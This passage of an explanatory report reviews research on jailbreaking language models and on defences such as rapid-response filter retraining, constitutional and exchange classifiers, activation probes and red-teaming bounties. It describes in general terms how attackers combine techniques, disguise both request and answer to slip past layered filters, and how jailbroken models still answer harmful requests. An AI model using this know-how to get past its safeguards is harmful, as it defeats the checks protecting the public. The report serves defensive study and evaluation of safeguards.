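The answers were not always very useful to an attacker. Their average harmfulness score was 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on one by Souly and colleagues.

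Differences between the tests could explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 despite these success rates. Timm and colleagues tested later models and needed a single combination to work on most requests in a domain. Qi and colleagues let the attacker find a different prompt for each request, so a model could fail their test but pass Timm and colleagues' if many combinations each worked on only a few requests. Qi and colleagues also let the attacker adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues did not allow.

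## Fixes after release and the attacks that follow

After releasing a model, developers can change its safeguards in response to the attacks they observe. Some retrain filters on those attacks, while others train filters to recognize harmful content however the attacker asks for it. Attacks that combine techniques have now been used against both approaches.

### Retraining a filter on a few examples

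Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that attackers will eventually break any defence, and asked how quickly a developer could recover. Their best method works as follows:

1. The developer finds a successful jailbreak in its records.
2. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer fine-tunes an input filter on the imitations and an equal number of ordinary, harmless prompts.
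4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before.

The tests covered GPT-4o and two small open models, with six families of attack. After seeing one example from each family, the retrained filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants it had not seen. Refusals of ordinary prompts barely rose.

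Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the imitations. Attacks from the two test sets succeeded 12% of the time on average without imitations, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 imitations per family.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks. These patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold but lost much more of their effect on variants than the fine-tuned filter did. A patch that matches an attack's wording is easier to get around than one that has learned something about its strategy.

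### Variants that add a second technique

In three of the six families, the unseen variant added another technique to the original. In the other three, it changed a detail of the original technique or used more of it. Some of the added techniques were of kinds the filter had already been trained on in a different family. When the filter blocked a variant with one of these additions, its training had carried over to a new combination of at least partly familiar parts, which is evidence in favour of patching.

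The evidence is partial because the 93.6% figure averages all six families, including those whose variants added nothing. The filter's training also included some combinations, since one of the families mixed several techniques.

Peng and colleagues also measured refusals on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not on harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, so the filter may have learned only to reject the disguises. They chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the attack until something worked. They acknowledge that attackers who know about rapid response may be able to design attacks around it.

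The method also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attacks, and on those attacks doing limited harm. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, which gives the developer time to react. If a single answer could cause great harm, a patch made after the attack comes too late to prevent it.

### Filters trained from written rules

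Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from the content the developer wants to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help someone acquire restricted ones. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers trained two filters on these examples.

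One filter reads the user's prompt. The other reads the model's answer as it appears, and after each word or piece of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system cuts the answer off.

The output filter depends less on knowing the attacker's techniques because it relies on the same similarity between harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues used in training. However, an attacker can also get the model to disguise its answer.

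But Anthropic still used a list of techniques. Sharma and colleagues rewrote their training examples using translation, paraphrase, known jailbreaks and combinations of these, and found that more kinds of rewriting generally improved the filters. Because the filters were trained on combinations, the results can't show whether training on each technique separately would have been enough.

### Red-teaming the first version

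Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak strategy. An estimated 183 people took part, spending roughly 4,700 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but nobody got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer had to have only half the detail an unprotected model would give to count.

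When the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report covered more than five questions. Participants could do slightly better by using different jailbreaks for different questions, as an attacker who could choose from all the attacks would, but none covered more than six. In many of the best reports, participants took advantage of the grading by asking milder versions of the questions or getting very long answers that happened to include many of the expected points.

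The prototype was too restrictive to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A second version used smaller filters and a longer list of permitted content. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

To test the second version, Sharma and colleagues automatically combined smaller techniques into jailbreaks. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text changes that did not appear in the rewritten training examples. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to less than 5%.

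This is good evidence that a filter can resist composed attacks made from unfamiliar parts. It may slightly overstate that resistance, because the researchers used their jailbreak dataset to set the filters' thresholds. They also did not compare composed attacks with the individual techniques in them, so the filters could have a weakness to particular combinations that the overall figure doesn't show.

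### What each layer contributes

Constitutional classifiers work alongside the model's own safety training, so an attack has to get past several layers. Sharma and colleagues estimated what each layer adds by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from the red-teaming program.

| Safeguards | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
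| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters. The output filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had passed the input filter.

Further testing found that attackers could disguise the request well enough to pass the first filter and have the model disguise its answer well enough to pass the second. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier", a filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks innocent by itself may look harmful next to the request.

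A larger filter that reads both sides of an exchange takes more compute, so the final system first screens every exchange with a low-compute probe on the model's activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate filter, and the system then decides from a weighted average of the two scores.

The probe also makes the system more robust. On attacks by human red-teamers, its scores correlated less with the separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Adding a different kind of detector therefore helped more than adding a second filter.

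### Results for the newer systems

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four systems in turn. In the table, a "serious jailbreak" is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column gives the running cost of the filters relative to the first system.

| System | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
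|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 serious jailbreaks against the first system were universal, meaning they got it to answer all eight questions. No universal jailbreak was found for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the bounty program found none for the third system either, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence that a system is secure than it seems.

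The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per query, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the first and final systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The target questions, the payment rules and the models behind the filters also changed between tests.

The cost savings are much clearer. The system also refused only one exchange in 2,000 over a month of real traffic. But ordinary traffic probably contains few harmless requests in elaborate disguises, so this rate is weak evidence of whether the system can tell such requests from attacks.

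### Did fixes lead attackers to combine techniques?

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, argues that stronger safeguards have pushed attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. The 28 jailbreaks in the paper seem to support this, since its catalogue lists more than one mechanism for 17 of them. Twenty of the 28 came from bounty participants and professional red-teaming organizations, and the other eight were already public.

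Combinations are more common among the red-teamers' jailbreaks (14 of 20) than among the public ones (3 of 8). We would expect this if strong filters had made single techniques less useful. But with so few jailbreaks, randomly dividing the 28 into groups of the same sizes would produce a difference this large in the same direction about 12% of the time. The two groups also had different aims. Bounty participants earned money for getting past filters by any means, while academic researchers often isolate one mechanism to study it.

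A more basic problem is that a collection of successful attacks can't show what attackers tried. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts with single techniques and 100 with combinations, both before and after a fix, with these invented results:

| | Successes before the fix | Successes after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts with one technique | 30 | 2 |
| 100 attempts with a combination | 30 | 10 |

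The fix cut the success of combinations by two thirds, but their share of successful attacks rose from half to 83%, even though attackers had changed nothing. Someone who collected only the successful attacks would miss the drop and might conclude that attackers had switched to combinations.

Even if attackers did change their methods, fixes may not be the reason, because combinations also become more useful as models get better at following complicated prompts. The chat logs behind WildTeaming contain combinations that people used before Anthropic introduced these filters.

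Some direct evidence indicates that safeguards can force attackers to combine techniques. Peng and colleagues found that the ordinary form of one technique never got past their input filter. The attack began to work after they added an element aimed at the filter. In the attacks on Anthropic's first pair of filters, the attacker had to disguise both the request and the answer.

In both examples, the obstacle was an additional layer of defence, not a patch for one technique. If each layer has a different weakness, a single prompt has to exploit all of those weaknesses to succeed. So we should expect successful attacks on layered systems to combine several techniques, even if the developer has never patched any of them individually.

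A developer could investigate the cause with dated records of both failed and successful attempts. Anthropic's filters cover only certain subjects, so the company could compare how often attackers combined techniques on covered and uncovered subjects, before and after it introduced the filters. A rise only on covered subjects would suggest that the filters caused it, while a similar rise on both would suggest another cause, such as more capable models.

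### What combining costs the attacker

If complicated jailbreaks made a model's answers much worse, forcing attackers to use them would be a partial success. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy of two attacks that had worked against the first pair of filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. It scored 32.3% under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but 49% under the other.

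The study of 28 jailbreaks suggests that this protection is fading. It applied each jailbreak to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks, tried ten ways of asking for an answer, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost only 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

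Jailbreaks that added more text to a prompt tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). Stacking techniques may therefore reduce accuracy, since each one usually adds instructions or encoded text. But length is an imperfect measure of stacking, because a single encoding can make a prompt much longer. The paper does not compare jailbreaks that use one mechanism with those that use several.

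How much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance also depends on the task. Across all the models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with some of the jailbreaks, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell by 40% on average when it carried out a task as an agent. An attacker who needs a few facts from a strong model loses little performance by using a complicated jailbreak, but one who needs help with a long project may lose more.

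The researchers tested only Anthropic models and assumed that jailbreaks would reduce performance on harmful questions about as much as on harmless ones. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks, including most of the combinations, rarely got past Anthropic's latest filters. But an automated attack that the catalogue lists under a single mechanism got past them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests, with almost no loss of accuracy.

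### When an old jailbreak still works

Attackers have no reason to combine techniques if an existing jailbreak still works. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model with publicly available weights. The model refused every harmful request when asked directly. But a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request tested, including requests about cyberattacks and weapons.

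The attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues could not tell whether DeepSeek had tried and failed to fix the public jailbreak or had never tried. Either way, regression tests like OpenAI's would have caught the problem before release.

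Open weights also limit what a developer can do after release. DeepSeek can add a filter to its own service or improve its next model, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone running such a copy can also leave out external filters, so the developer can't rely on rapid response to protect these copies.

Safeguards on other leading models are much harder to defeat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the July tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,000, about 240 times the $58 estimate for Grok 4.5. Whether an attacker needs a new combination therefore depends heavily on which model they choose.

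### Delaying release until the filters improve

A developer can also withhold a model until its misuse classifiers are ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

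The pause suggests that safeguards good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, even if attackers invent nothing new. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so the same rate of successful attacks does more harm. Amodei's explanation does not specify which attacks the classifiers missed, so it is unclear whether combinations influenced the decision.
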